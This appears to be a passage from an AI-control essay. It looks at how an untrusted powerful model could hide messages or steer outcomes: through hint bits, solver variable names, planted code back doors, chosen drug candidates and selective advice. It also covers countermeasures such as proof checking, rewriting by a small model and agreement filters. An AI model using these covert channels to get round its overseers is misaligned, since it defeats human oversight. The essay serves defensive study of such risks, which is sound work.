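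*Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasingly long hints from a worked line of reasoning. On 68% to 75% of problems, the model succeeded with some hints but failed with longer ones. The steps that mattered most tended to come early.

For research problems, the evidence comes from large models. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a commentary from May 2026, describes how the public model ChatGPT 5.5 reproduced a geometry disproof first found by an unreleased OpenAI model. The user told ChatGPT that a disproof existed, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand one. Public Claude models also needed help, in their case an old set of notes, to find the fast 3SUM algorithm. Neither case shows that a model small enough to trust could write out a 111-page proof.

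### How much a hint can carry

A short hint in free text can hold a lot of hidden information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token hint can carry up to 332 bits, enough for almost five card numbers. Free text could also instruct the small model to include a particular phrase. A hint made of up to five lemmas, chosen in order from a list of 100, carries at most about 33 bits.

Instead of using a short hint from Model A, an operator can sometimes have the small model try every possible hint, so that Model A has no influence on the result. A 10-bit hint has 1,024 possible values. If the small model succeeds once in 100 attempts with the right hint, trying them all takes about 100,000 attempts. For a 33-bit hint, trying every value would take about nine billion times as many attempts as using the right hint.

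The same arithmetic sets a minimum length for useful hints, because a hint of b bits can reduce the expected number of attempts by at most a factor of 2^b. If the small model would find a proof once in 10³⁰ attempts, it needs a hint of at least 93 bits to find one once in 100. Model A therefore has to be allowed to convey more information for harder discoveries.

Checking each hint before using it prevents false hints from doing harm. Clune, Barbosa and Avigad (2026), in *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction*, built a tool that does this in Lean. A powerful outside solver, cvc5, searches for a proof and passes on facts it found as hints. Lean's own tools then prove those facts and use them to prove the theorem. In one example, the solver supplied eight hints and the proof needed only three. Reconstruction sometimes fails, but when it works, the proof no longer depends on the solver.

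Even a proof made this way can contain leftover text from the solver. The example had a variable called BOUND_VARIABLE_4962, whose number had no effect on the argument. A hostile solver could hide about 13 bits in those four digits. Clune and colleagues rename the variable z to make the proof easier to read, which would also delete any message hidden in the number. An operator could have a simple program rename every variable and strip every comment.

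The small model must also be free of Model A's influence. Developers often train small models on text from larger ones, which can pass on traits that no reader would notice. In an experiment by Narang and colleagues, a model with a hidden preference for either pandas or eagles generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that named the animal. They trained one model on the panda sequences and another on the eagle sequences, along with examples that taught both to end replies with a joke. They then used agreement between the two models to write training data for a fresh model. The fresh model ended 86% of its replies with a joke, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original level.

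This removed a hidden trait without anyone having to find it. However, like other agreement filters, the method would also remove a skill that only Model A had.

### When the choice itself does harm

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* imagines a hostile genie in a bottle whose messages must pass through a filter that its owner controls. A companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, suggests asking for the solution to a problem with one correct, checkable answer, and reading it only if it passes the check. If a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people through the one it chooses. Rewriting by a small model helps with some kinds of answer much more than others:

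| Output | What a check can confirm | What the author can still choose | What a rewrite changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count of 84 | That the count is right | Whether to answer | Nothing, since there is only one correct number |
| Proof | That the theorem is true | The method and the wording | Most places where a message could hide |
| Program | That it passes the tests | Anything the tests leave open | Flaws in the code, but not in a design taken from the hint |
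| Molecule | That it passes the laboratory tests so far | Which suitable molecule to propose | Nothing, since the structure is the answer |
| Advice | That each stated fact is true | Which facts and options to mention | The wording, but not the recommendation |

A theorem's truth doesn't depend on its author's motives, so a properly checked one is safe to believe even if it comes from a hostile model. People can still use a true result to do harm, as with the attack on HAWK, but the danger would be the same if an honest model had found it.

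When the small model rewrites Model A's code, it may replace deliberate flaws with accidental ones. If Model A plants a back door in one program in 1,000 and the small model leaves a security hole in one in 50, the rewritten programs have more holes in total. But an attacker has to search for an accidental hole, while whoever planted a back door already knows where it is.

Rewriting a model's answer can't make a molecule safer. Suppose a trusted process lists 1,000 candidate drugs that pass the available tests, and 20 of them have a serious side effect that appears only after years. A malicious model that can predict the side effect could pick a harmful candidate every time, even though its choice would convey only about 10 bits. Picking at random instead would reduce the chance of harm to 2%. But if the malicious model supplied the list, all 1,000 candidates could be harmful.

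Advice is the hardest case because it can mislead by what it leaves out. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the business exclude clients with certain characteristics. Every figure in the plan could be correct. They argue that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is.

An overseer can reduce this influence by having people set the options and the criteria before Model A sees the question. Model A could still steer events through a series of small decisions. Twenty decisions with two acceptable options each allow about a million combinations, and the model could pick any of them. Tossing a coin between acceptable options would prevent this, but the overseer would lose Model A's judgement about which option is better.
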